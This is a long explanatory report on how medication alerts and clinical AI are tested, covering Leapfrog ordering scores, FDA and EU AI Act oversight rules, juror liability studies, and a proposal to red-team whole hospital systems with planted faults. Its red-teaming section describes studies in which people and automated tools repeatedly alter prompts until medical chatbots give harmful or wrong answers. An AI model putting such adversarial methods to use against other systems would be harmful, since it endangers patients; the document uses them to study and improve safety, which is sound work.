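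Leapfrog checks for excessive alerts using low-priority combinations such as captopril with hydrochlorothiazide, two common blood-pressure drugs. But the results did not count toward the overall score in the version of the test described in *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety* (Holmgren and Bates, 2021). A hospital could therefore have raised its score by switching on more alerts, including many that its doctors would learn to ignore.

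Research on UK nurses suggests that the number of alerts matters. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode alerts more often than those who received fewer than 10. Part of the evidence is self-reported, and busier shifts could have caused both the extra alerts and the overrides.

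Researchers have tried ranking alerts by severity, making clinicians justify overrides of serious ones, and using machine learning to hide alerts that a particular prescriber tends to reject. The review found that each was feasible at single hospitals. The machine-learning approach is risky because a doctor who habitually dismisses correct warnings would train the software to hide them.

Blocking an order outright doesn't depend on anyone heeding an alert. Leapfrog Group's *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (2025) recommends blocking only the few orders that are never acceptable. An alert is the right response to a combination such as warfarin and the antibiotic Bactrim. Bactrim can increase warfarin's effect, but a doctor may have a good reason to prescribe both and monitor the patient's clotting.

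Hospitals also build unhelpful alerts of their own. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one that reminds doctors to check a new patient's home medicines. It goes off if the doctor opens the list before the pharmacist has finished with it, when the doctor can't yet act on the reminder. Another prompts nurses to request a suicide assessment because of an old entry for depression in the patient's record, whatever the reason for the current admission.

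Local configuration can improve a product as well as weaken it. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025) describes how staff from several professions at Erlangen University Hospital in Germany evaluated a medication-alert system and adjusted it before launch. A hospital that removes alerts this way needs to check that it has removed only the needless ones. In the 2018 scores, nearly a fifth of potentially fatal orders drew no warning, which suggests that many hospitals had lost important alerts too.

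### Rising scores

Classen and colleagues found that hospitals' average score on the test rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. Scores on basic checks, such as those for allergies, rose from 69.8% to 85.6%, and scores on advanced checks, which mostly need more information about the patient, rose from 29.6% to 46.1%. More recent scores average about 75%, according to Co and colleagues. The comparison over time is imperfect because only 157 hospitals took the test in 2009, compared with 1,812 in 2018. Hospitals that volunteer may also be more interested in safety than those that don't.

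Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026) reports that the share of hospitals meeting its standard for computerised ordering rose from 66% in 2018 to 90% in 2025. But Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026) shows that a hospital can meet this standard even if its software warns about only 60% of dangerous orders, as long as prescribers enter at least 85% of medication orders through the system.

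Publishing the results seems to encourage hospitals to fix their settings. In 2017, hospitals that scored at least 50% received the top rating, and those just below received the next one down. Holmgren and Bates compared hospitals just above and just below that line, which should otherwise have been much alike. Those just below it improved by 8.4 percentage points more over the following year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 16.8, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The extra improvement came mainly from basic checks, and Holmgren and Bates found no evidence that these hospitals had added needless alerts to achieve it.

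Leapfrog also counts the ordering test towards the letter grades it gives whole hospitals. LaPointe (2026) reports in *Florida AG sues Leapfrog over ‘bogus’ hospital grades* that Florida's attorney general sued over those grades in November 2026, alleging that Leapfrog had passed off unvetted penalties as expert-backed grades.

### Do higher scores mean fewer injuries?

Co and colleagues cite an earlier study of 1,000 admissions at five hospitals between 2008 and 2010, in which the rate of preventable drug injuries was 43% lower for every five-point increase in a hospital's test score. The study doesn't establish that the test is a good guide to patients' safety, because with so few hospitals, something else about the better ones, such as more careful pharmacists, could easily have produced the same pattern.

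The estimate also becomes implausible when extrapolated. It implies that raising a hospital's score from 65.7% to 94% would prevent about 96% of its preventable drug injuries, even though clinicians override most alerts and some errors happen after the order, when a nurse gives the drug. Higher scores may well prevent some injuries, but the 43% figure is not a sound basis for predicting how many.

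Clinicians' ratings of their software are only weakly related to how it performs on safety tests, so they can't replace testing. *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (Classen, Longhurst and colleagues, 2023) compared safety test scores at 112 hospitals with 5,689 clinicians' ratings of their record systems. A one-point difference in a clinician's rating, on a five-point scale, went with a difference of only 1.1 percentage points in the hospital's score, while hospitals' scores ranged from 29.7% to 97.3%.

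### Testing a model instead of a rule

All these results concern fixed rules, which respond the same way each time a doctor enters the same order for the same patient, so one try per order is enough. An LLM that checks prescriptions might give a warning on one try and omit it on the next. If it omitted the warning 10% of the time, a tester would need 29 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. Entering the Leapfrog orders takes a prescriber about an hour, so entering them all 29 times would take about 29 hours.

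Scoring would also be harder. A prescriber can record a standard alert by ticking a box, but the danger might appear in the fourth sentence of a reassuring paragraph from an LLM, and someone would have to decide whether that counts as a warning.

Co and colleagues expect AI systems to vary between hospitals even more than rule-based systems do, because their output depends on local data as well as settings. Their performance can also drift as the data change. The researchers recommend testing AI used for medication orders with something similar to the Leapfrog test, at least once a year and perhaps more often. Yearly testing may be too infrequent, because a supplier can update the software overnight.

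## What testing do regulators and courts already expect?

The Leapfrog test is voluntary for hospitals, but a company usually has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a medical device in the United States. If mistakes in using the device could seriously harm someone, the FDA expects the company to watch people use it first. The same method works for AI products, but much decision-support software falls outside the FDA's device rules. Even when the rules apply, they don't require a company to test what users do when the AI is wrong.

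### Watching people use a device

Human-factors validation tests, late in a product's development, whether its intended users can operate it without making dangerous mistakes. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) describes how to do it. The company first identifies the critical tasks, those that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all, such as setting the dose on an infusion pump.

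People who represent the real users then perform every critical task. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group, so a product for both nurses and patients would need at least 30. The company's own employees don't count, except in rare cases. Participants use the final version of the product in simulated conditions, with dim lighting, alarms or interruptions if real users would face them. They get only the training real users would get, and some time has to pass before the test because people forget. Testers don't ask them to think aloud, since people don't do that in normal use.

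Afterwards, the testers interview participants about every mistake and near miss and look for its cause in the design. In the Septra case, asking the resident how she came to order 38½ pills would have identified the unit on the screen as the cause. A company that responds to a dangerous mistake with clearer instructions or more training must show that these work. The FDA prefers design changes over alerts, and alerts over written cautions and training, which people have to remember. A general notice that AI can make mistakes counts as a written caution.

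The FDA revised this guidance in August 2026 for the first time in ten years. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the core expectations have not changed. The revision mainly brings the FDA's definitions closer to IEC 62366-1, the international standard on making medical devices safe to use. The standard's process is similar to the FDA's. Manufacturers identify the situations where a mistake could cause harm, improve the design through early tests, and evaluate the final version with users.

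Accepting a wrong diagnosis from an AI can count as a use error under the 2016 definition. The definition covers an action that the manufacturer did not expect and whose potentially harmful result the user did not expect, as long as a device failure was not the only cause. If the manufacturer expected doctors to check the diagnosis, failing to check it would count. But the guidance doesn't specifically require a company to include wrong advice from its product in the test. If the AI is right throughout the test, 15 doctors could accept everything it suggests and the product would pass.

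A company might also argue that a doctor who skips the checks described in the instructions is misusing the product. According to Research Collective's *Revised human factors guidance*, the FDA now defines "abnormal use" as a deliberate departure from normal use that the manufacturer could not reasonably prevent through further changes to the interface. The company's argument should usually fail when the cause is automation bias, because doctors often don't skip the check deliberately, and experiments have shown that the display affects how many errors people catch.

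Fifteen participants are enough to find a serious design fault but too few to measure how often users miss a model's error. A fault that affects one user in five has about a 96% chance of appearing at least once. But if 10 of the 15 accepted a piece of wrong advice, the true miss rate could be from 38% to 88%, and if none did, it could be as high as 18%. The FDA doesn't ask for a rate. It considers the probability of use errors very hard to determine and gives more weight to how severe the harm could be.

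### Which results the FDA sees

Companies don't always have to send the FDA their human factors test results. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, describes the agency's May 2026 guidance, which divides applications into three categories. If a company modifies a device in a way that doesn't affect its use, a conclusion and short summary are enough. If there are no critical tasks, or the changes don't affect them, the company explains why it isn't submitting a test. It submits a full report with validation results only if critical tasks are involved and the interface's history, its complexity or weak safeguards justify one. Lenz expects FDA reviewers to ask for results in other cases too.

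At a public meeting on these rules, recorded in FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), officials gave the example of software that detects lesions in the gut. If the company improves the detection algorithm without changing the interface, it needs to send only the short summary. But replacing an infusion pump's monochrome screen with a colour touchscreen calls for a new validation study.

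The first example assumes that a better algorithm doesn't change what users do. But the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study spent less time on each résumé when they had a better AI, and doctors might look less carefully at the gut once they learn that the software has improved. The officials stressed that the categories determine only what a company submits, and that the company should still decide whether to run a test. A careful company could test the new algorithm with doctors, but the FDA's example gives it little reason to.

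### Software that escapes the device rules

US law doesn't treat all decision support as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some of it, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a slightly corrected version on 29 January. Software is exempt if it meets all four of these conditions:

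- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- It allows the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

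The first three examples in the table assume that the professional can review the basis.

| What the software does | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Warns a doctor that two drugs interact | Not a device |
| Ranks treatment options for a patient's arthritis | Not a device |
| Recommends one antibiotic when only one option is appropriate | Does not intend to enforce the device rules |
| Predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours | Device |
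| Raises an alarm for sepsis | Device |
| Finds abnormalities in a scan | Device |
| Gives treatment recommendations to patients | Device |

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) calls the revision a helpful clarification, not a fundamental move towards deregulation. One change is that the FDA now treats software that gives a single recommendation leniently, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*. The FDA still says software fails the third condition if it gives a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction, whereas a list of options can meet it, presumably because a list leaves more to the doctor. Yet in Spitzer's study, radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong first choice far more often when it came in a list of five diagnoses than when it came in a short answer.

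For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers tell clinicians what information the software uses, how they built and tested the algorithm, and whether any of the patient's data are missing. It also recommends putting the most relevant information first to avoid overloading the reader. For example, one tool trained on 100,000 cases to suggest follow-up after a mammogram fails this condition and remains a device because clinicians can't find out which facts about the patient influenced a recommendation.

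The guidance also discusses automation bias, including errors of commission and omission. The FDA reasons that people over-rely on software more in urgent situations because they have no time to consider other information. It therefore does not accept that software for urgent decisions can meet the fourth condition, no matter how clear its explanations are.

This is a sensible rule for emergencies, but clinicians can be short of time in routine work too. A doctor with 50 messages to answer may have only a minute for each. The FDA's guidance doesn't discuss LLMs, and its examples don't include software that drafts replies to patients. In Biro's study, physicians using this kind of software missed two thirds of the planted errors.

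The fourth condition also requires only that clinicians be able to review the advice, whether or not they do. Qazi's doctors had the antibody result that contradicted the AI's diagnosis, and heatmaps did little to help clinicians resist a biased model. The FDA says only that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases. A developer could therefore avoid the device rules, including human-factors validation, by displaying information that few clinicians read.

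Software that advises patients can't use this exemption, although the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules for some of it. General chatbots are harder to classify because whether a product is a device depends on its maker's intended use, and a company can say its chatbot is not for diagnosis or treatment even if millions of people use it that way.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk systems, a category that includes many AI medical devices and software for triaging emergency patients.

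Most of the article concerns design. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must build it so that people can oversee it effectively. The design must enable the people in charge of oversight to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. The provider can leave some of these measures to the hospital, and Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

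Article 14 does not require individual doctors to check each output or catch any particular share of errors. Awareness that an automated aid can fail is also a weak safeguard, since Skitka's students knew this and still followed most of their aid's bad recommendations.

Article 9 requires providers to test, using measures chosen in advance, that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, including the oversight requirement in Article 14. A regulator could read the two articles together as requiring evidence that real users can oversee the system. But neither mentions a miss rate, so a provider could argue that an override button and a training course are enough. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the Act has no such rule for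 diagnoses.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists individually, such as emergency triage, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Those other laws still apply, and the one on medical devices already requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use errors.

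### Doctors who overrule a correct AI

Courts usually get involved only after a patient has been harmed, but the prospect of a lawsuit can affect how doctors treat AI advice beforehand. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), a news report from November 2026, describes simulated malpractice cases run by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues. The study itself appeared in NEJM AI in June 2025, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

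2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied whether the story included an AI and, if it did, whether the AI had found the abnormality or missed it too. They also told some participants how often the AI was wrong. All participants then judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient, and a "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff.

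When a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had found, 72.9% of participants sided with the plaintiff, a higher share than when the AI had also missed it. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives fuller figures for the lung cancer case.

| What the AI had found | Sided with the plaintiff | Sided with the plaintiff after learning the AI's error rate |
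|---|---|---|
| No cancer, like the radiologist | 63.5% | 56.4% |
| Cancer, unlike the radiologist | 78.7% | 73.1% |

Disagreeing with the AI therefore raised the share of participants who blamed the radiologist by about 15 percentage points. In the second row, the participants given an error rate were told that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms, yet nearly three quarters of them still blamed the radiologist. Giving participants the error rate had a larger effect in the brain bleed case.

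A single yes-or-no answer is a rough guide to a trial, in which jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate. The AI was also right whenever it disagreed with the radiologist, so these figures don't show how jurors would treat a doctor who followed a false alarm. An earlier experiment, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose decision had harmed a patient, and varied whether the doctor had accepted or rejected the AI's advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, summarise the US evidence as showing that lay jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting AI advice. Their own study concerns countries where court-appointed experts decide instead.

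This pressure could raise the miss rate for false alarms. In an invented example, an AI flags 100 scans and half the flags are wrong. A radiologist who isn't worried about lawsuits dismisses 40 of the 50 false alarms and, by mistake, five of the 50 real findings. A worried one dismisses only 20 of the false alarms and one real finding. The miss rate for false alarms rises from 20% to 60%. As a result, 20 more patients have follow-up tests they don't need, and four more have tests they do need. That might be a good exchange for brain bleeds, but it might not be for small lung nodules that lead to biopsies.

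Accepting an AI's all-clear also carries legal risk. When the AI and the radiologist both missed the cancer, most participants still sided with the plaintiff. Bettelheim also reports that Bernstein's team found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce a doctor's legal risk, so doctors would have a legal reason to review carefully if they had time. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants developers to disclose performance data. Disclosure would help doctors in court if real jurors respond to error rates as Bernstein's participants did.

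### A correct page elsewhere

An operator can also be liable for what its AI tells the public. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions, and that another page on its website gave the correct policy. Blanchard and colleagues note that the tribunal rejected the first argument and held the airline responsible despite the correct page. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know which part of the site was accurate.

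The ruling came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, involved a few hundred dollars and doesn't bind other courts. It concerned a correct page elsewhere on the website and didn't address disclaimers on the chatbot itself. Still, a hospital whose chatbot wrongly told a patient on warfarin that ibuprofen was safe might get little protection from an accurate leaflet elsewhere on its website. The tribunal's reasoning also fits evidence that many chatbot users never open another page.

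### Does any rule require counting missed errors?

None of these rules explicitly requires anyone to measure how often users miss a system's errors.

| Rule | What it examines | When it would lead someone to count missed errors |
|---|---|---|
| FDA human-factors validation | Whether users can perform critical tasks safely | If the company includes wrong outputs in its test |
| FDA guidance on decision support | Whether clinicians can review the basis for advice | If the developer runs a usability test that includes wrong outputs |
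| Articles 9 and 14 of the EU AI Act | Whether people can oversee the system effectively | If regulators demand evidence from real users |
| Malpractice law | Whether one doctor took enough care with one patient | Only if a lawyer introduces such figures as evidence |

All four still depend on someone reviewing the output well. AHRQ describes the clinician as the "final filter" for AI output and warns that clinicians do not always review it effectively or consistently.

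The FDA could close part of the gap without a new law. Its definition of a critical task already covers rejecting a wrong recommendation when accepting it could seriously harm a patient. If the agency said so in its guidance, it could expect companies to include wrong outputs in their validation tests, define success in advance and investigate each time a user failed to reject one. Drug-interaction alerts and other exempt software would still not be covered, and a hospital would still have to find out how its own staff use the product.

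## What should a red team test besides the model?

Hospitals and AI companies can look for errors that users miss without waiting for a rule to require it. Red teaming would be a natural way to do this, but in medicine it has mostly meant testing the model alone. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a 2026 review, describes red teaming as experts deliberately trying to make a system generate harmful or inaccurate outputs. By that description, a bad answer counts as a failure whether or not anyone would have acted on it.

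### What medical red teams count

*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, 2025) reports an exercise of this kind. Eighty clinicians, students and technical professionals worked in teams to write prompts that might make ChatGPT fail, such as requests for treatment plans, summaries of notes and letters to patients. The researchers collected responses to 376 prompts from four versions of the model. Of the 1,504 responses, 303 (20.1%) were inappropriate, meaning unsafe, inaccurate, biased or in breach of a patient's privacy.

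OpenAI has since replaced all four versions, so the 20.1% is a poor guide to current models, but another result is still useful. GPT-3.5, the oldest version, responded appropriately to 279 prompts, but at least one of the three newer versions failed on 81 of those (29%). Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, since an LLM can answer the same prompt differently each time and the newer versions had three opportunities to fail. Even so, a hospital can't assume that an updated model will handle appropriately every prompt that the old one did.

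A larger exercise from 2026 also tested models in isolation. Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, in *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, tested 11 models on 690 written scenarios. Average scores ranged from 0.791 to 0.984 out of 1, but a model with a high average could still fail seriously. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 but scored zero on at least one scenario.

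GPT-5 did the initial scoring, although it was also one of the models tested and came second. Human reviewers then checked about 10% of the responses, including all the high-risk ones. They found that the automated scores were too high for sympathetic answers that left out a safety step. All the researchers work for John Snow Labs, a company that sells healthcare AI.

Automated audits can cover far more than human teams can. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, used software that keeps altering a medical question until the model fails or the attempts run out. The median model eventually gave wrong answers to 94% of the questions it had first answered correctly. That figure measures how well models withstand a persistent opponent, not how often a doctor or patient would see a wrong answer. *Who Does What in AI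 Auditing?* (2026) notes that automation lacks the understanding of context needed to identify real-world harm.

Some researchers now grade answers for the harm they could do, not only for accuracy. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark from doctors' written questions to specialists, and by mid-2026 had used it to test 20 LLMs and four clinical AI tools. Following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. In more than 80% of the severe errors, the system left out something the patient needed. The scoring was strict and often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) replaces the physicians who grade such answers with a panel of LLMs, which makes grading cheaper but still examines only the answer.

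In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 physicians wrote better plans with AI than without it, but they often left out good recommendations the AI had given them. The researchers planted no errors, so the study is more informative about under-reliance than over-reliance.

Such studies are unusual. Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 247 evaluations of medical LLMs from before mid-January 2025. They sorted the results into categories such as accuracy, fairness and privacy, but no category covers what the user decided.

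### Why test more than the model

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that AI developers have narrowed the practice of red teaming. It began in Prussian war games, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and computer security specialists later adopted it. Besides testing software, these specialists may send staff fake emails to see who reveals a password, or try to get into the building. A company with secure software can still lose its data when an employee opens the wrong attachment. Similarly, a patient can be harmed when a doctor sends a model's faulty draft.

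Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to examine an AI system at every stage, from the decision to build it through its retirement. At the design stage, for example, testers would ask whether users might rely on the system too much and how it communicates uncertainty. Once it is in use, they would look for declining performance and alert fatigue.

This is an argument from principle, without data showing that broader red teaming finds more dangerous faults. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that methods from computer security may not work as well for AI. In medicine, however, experiments have shown that harm depends on more than the model's answer. The physicians in Biro's study all saw the same faulty drafts, but some corrected errors that others sent to the patient, a difference that testing the model alone would not have revealed.

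A red team's findings also depend on its instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and concluded that "risk coverage is a design decision rather than a discovery". In their simulations, changing only the instructions changed how often attacks succeeded. They didn't compare tests of a model with tests of a whole system, but the same reasoning applies. A red team told to make a chatbot give dangerous advice is unlikely to report that the hospital's screen cuts off the last line of a patient's message.

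### Usability testing, cost and transfer

This kind of red teaming shares some methods with usability testing. Specialists in human factors already study how people use medical AI, and MedTech Intelligence's *The Human Side of AI Medical Devices* describes automation bias as one of the problems they have to consider. But a product can pass a usability test without showing users any wrong advice. A red team would deliberately introduce the faults likely to do most harm and follow each one past the first user to the pharmacist, the nurse or the patient.

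If a usability laboratory did all that, a hospital wouldn't need a separate red team. The overlap is a good reason for red teams to recruit human-factors specialists. Majumdar and colleagues point out that many AI red teamers have no training outside their technical field.

Cost is a more serious objection, because clinicians' time is expensive. If each draft took three minutes, a study the size of Biro's would use 18 hours of physicians' time, plus the work of writing the cases and setting up the software. But testers can do much of the work without clinicians. For example, they can delete an allergy from a fictitious patient's record and see whether the software detects the omission. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) recommends this method, known as fault injection, to test whether an AI agent detects missing or contradictory information.

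Testing in a live record system would put real patients at risk, but *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* describes a separate environment for testing AI on patient messages. Hospitals also have plenty of material for realistic test cases. The study that Dartmouth describes drew on 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors.

Simulated clinicians could reduce the cost further. In *SimClinician*, researchers set how readily a simulated clinician overrides the AI and then run many cases. This can help them decide which designs to try on people, but they can't use it to estimate how often real clinicians miss an error, because they chose the simulated clinician's behaviour.

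The last objection is that a result from one hospital may not hold at another, and the spread of Leapfrog scores supports it. But hospitals can share test cases and still produce their own results, as they do with Leapfrog. The supplier can also do some of the testing. A display that hides the end of long messages probably does so at every hospital, so the supplier can find that fault once for all its customers. Each hospital still has to test its own data feeds, alert settings and staff.

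### A proposed set of test cases

The table below is a proposal that nobody has yet tried as a whole. Testers would plant each fault in a copy of the hospital's system, with fictitious patients and the staff who would normally handle the case.

| Stage | Fault to plant | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Another patient's results appear in the record | Reasoning only: the AI's answer could be right for the wrong person |
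| Input | An old result looks current | One study linked 2.6% of diagnostic errors at two medical centres to copying and pasting, according to Chang and colleagues |
| Input | An allergy is missing from the record | Indirect: hospitals struggle to keep pregnancy status up to date |
| Input | The screen expects mg/kg and the doctor types mg | The Septra overdose |
| Display | The end of a message or answer is hidden | Google put a health warning behind a "Show more" button |
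| Display | The wrong option is already selected | A default of three doses a day led to phenytoin poisoning |
| Display | A wrong answer carries high confidence | An AI in Rainey's study was almost certain of a wrong verdict, but the effect on readers is unknown |
| Display | A warning that should appear does not | In 2018, hospitals using Medi-Span got no warning for about a third of dangerous test orders |
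| Display | The right warning appears among many irrelevant ones | Clinicians override most drug-interaction alerts |
| Timing | Wrong advice appears before the doctor has judged the case | Vets did slightly worse when they saw wrong advice first, a gap that could be chance |
| Timing | The case arrives at the end of a shift | Plausible, but without a direct test |
| Timing | Fifty other messages are waiting | Lijo's model predicts about twice as many missed errors when the reviewer's time becomes twice as valuable |
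| Later checks | A nurse or pharmacist assumes that someone has reviewed the output | The nurse in the Septra case took a barcode scan as confirmation |
| Change | The supplier updates the model | Newer versions of ChatGPT failed on some prompts that GPT-3.5 had handled appropriately |
| Change | The system goes down | Indirect: slow internet connections caused queues at clinics in Thailand |
| Change | Someone alters the alert settings | Hospitals with the same software scored very differently on the Leapfrog test |
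| Silence | The system fails to flag a sick patient | Students in Skitka's simulations missed about 40% of the events that their aid did not announce |

The evidence is uneven, and the timing rows most need more of it. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* and *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) both warn about automation bias under time pressure, but neither adds new measurements to the mixed evidence. A row with weak evidence is still worth testing if the fault could kill someone and is easy to plant.

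Disagreeing with the AI should take as much effort in the test as it does in the clinic. BMJ Future Health (2026) gives the example of a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst after an AI has flagged it as probable cancer. To overrule the AI, the specialist has to document the decision, justify not doing a biopsy and accept the risk of a lawsuit if the AI was right. If test participants can reject the same flag with one click, they will probably reject false alarms more often than they would in practice.

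Faults also occur together. In the Septra case, the unit on the screen would have mattered much less if staff had routinely read alerts. The 17 faults in the table make 136 pairs, which is too many to test all of them. A sensible order would be to test single faults first and then combine those that tend to occur together, such as a long queue and a draft that is ready to send.

### One message through every stage

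Suppose the patient whose calf swelled after a long flight writes on a Friday afternoon and adds at the end that she has been out of breath on the stairs since that morning. A clot may have travelled to her lungs, so she needs emergency care now. The AI drafts a sympathetic reply that recommends rest and offers an appointment next week. Every sentence would be appropriate for a pulled muscle, but the draft fails to tell her to go to an emergency department.

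LLMs seem especially prone to errors of omission. In *IatroBench* (2026), all six models caused some harm by omission, and in most of them it outweighed the harm from bad advice. The wording of a prompt also affects how often a model makes errors. *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes* tested an LLM on 80 fictional cases, each worded as a patient, a general physician and an orthopaedic specialist might put it. The LLM made the most safety-critical errors on the patient's version, particularly failures to recognise urgency.

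Reviewers may also find omissions harder to spot than other errors, according to *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes. Human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, but a missing instruction, unlike a garbled word, leaves nothing on the page for a reviewer to notice.

| Stage | What the testers do | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
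| Model | Give the model the patient's full message | The draft tells her to go to an emergency department now | The draft leaves this out, however good the rest is |
| Input | Remove the sentence about breathlessness before the message reaches the model | The software reports that the message is incomplete and writes no draft | It writes a draft as if nothing were missing |
| Display | Show the faulty draft first and hide the end of her message until the doctor clicks | The doctor opens the full message and tells her to get emergency care | The doctor sends a reply without that instruction, edited or not |
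| Timing | Show the draft before or after the doctor's own judgement, early in a session or after 40 other messages | Doctors add the instruction under all these conditions | They leave it out under any of them |
| Later checks | Send the faulty reply to a test account, then have the "patient" write back that she is resting but still breathless | The nurse who reads this gets her emergency care | The nurse assumes that the doctor has already dealt with the breathlessness |
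| Change | Update the model, take the drafting tool offline or switch off the alert for urgent symptoms | Staff rerun the case before each update or new setting goes live, and still see her message during the outage | The change goes live without a check, or her message waits until the tool is back |
| Silence | Have the filter file her message as routine | Someone reads it within the hospital's time limit for emergencies | It waits until Monday |

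The model test needs a fixed rule that fails any draft that lacks the instruction. Otherwise, an automated scorer might reward the sympathetic tone, as it did in the exercise by Feier and colleagues. From the display stage onwards, the testers should use the same faulty draft even if the current model writes a correct one. If they used the correct draft, the doctor would have no error to catch, and the testers would not learn what happens when the model makes one.

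Each draft should also look exactly as it would at work. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* reproduces a draft that already ended with a statement that a named person had reviewed and edited it. If a doctor sent such a draft unread, the statement would be false, but a nurse who saw it later could reasonably think that someone had considered the breathlessness. Testers could show the reply to some nurses with that line and to others without it. If more nurses act when the line is absent, the hospital should remove it, or have the software add it only after a real edit.

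Comparing results from different stages can also show what to fix. If most doctors miss the problem when the end of the message is hidden but catch it when they can see the whole message, the hospital should change the screen before it spends money on training. If they miss the problem either way but catch it when they have to judge the message before seeing a draft, the hospital could delay the draft for messages that mention certain symptoms.

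Testers should record both whether each stage passed and whether the patient would have received help in time. A nurse who catches the error on Friday afternoon protects that patient, but the same message might arrive on a night when no nurse reads the replies.

This case can only reveal missed emergencies. A doctor who sent every patient with a sore leg to hospital would pass it, so the full set also needs drafts that correctly recommend rest.

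### Choosing which cases to run first

No hospital could run every case with every group of staff, so testers have to choose. Engineers often use failure mode and effects analysis, which ranks possible faults by how serious they are, how often they occur and how likely someone is to catch them. They usually score each factor from 1 to 10 and multiply the three scores. Estimated rates are better where they exist, because one fault can be a thousand times as common as another, a difference too large for a ten-point scale.

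To rate severity, a red team could borrow the scale used by Wu and colleagues, whose specialists rated each mistake as mild, moderate or severe by the medical harm it could do. A mistake counted as severe only if all three raters agreed. That rule is sensible for comparing models because it prevents one pessimist from deciding the result. The opposite rule is safer for choosing what to test. If even one of three clinicians thinks a fault could kill, the case should stay on the list until someone has tested it.

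How often a fault occurs depends partly on how people use the system. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians in a Dutch-speaking setting started from the AI's draft for 58% of 919 replies, a far larger share than in two of the pilots in Hu's review. But they kept more than a tenth of the draft's text in only about a quarter of all the replies. A hospital that relies heavily on drafts therefore has more reason to test them than one where clinicians usually discard them.

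Incident reports are another source, but they undercount the faults that matter most here, which are the ones people are bad at catching. If nobody notices that a draft left out urgent advice, nobody reports it, and the fault looks rare.

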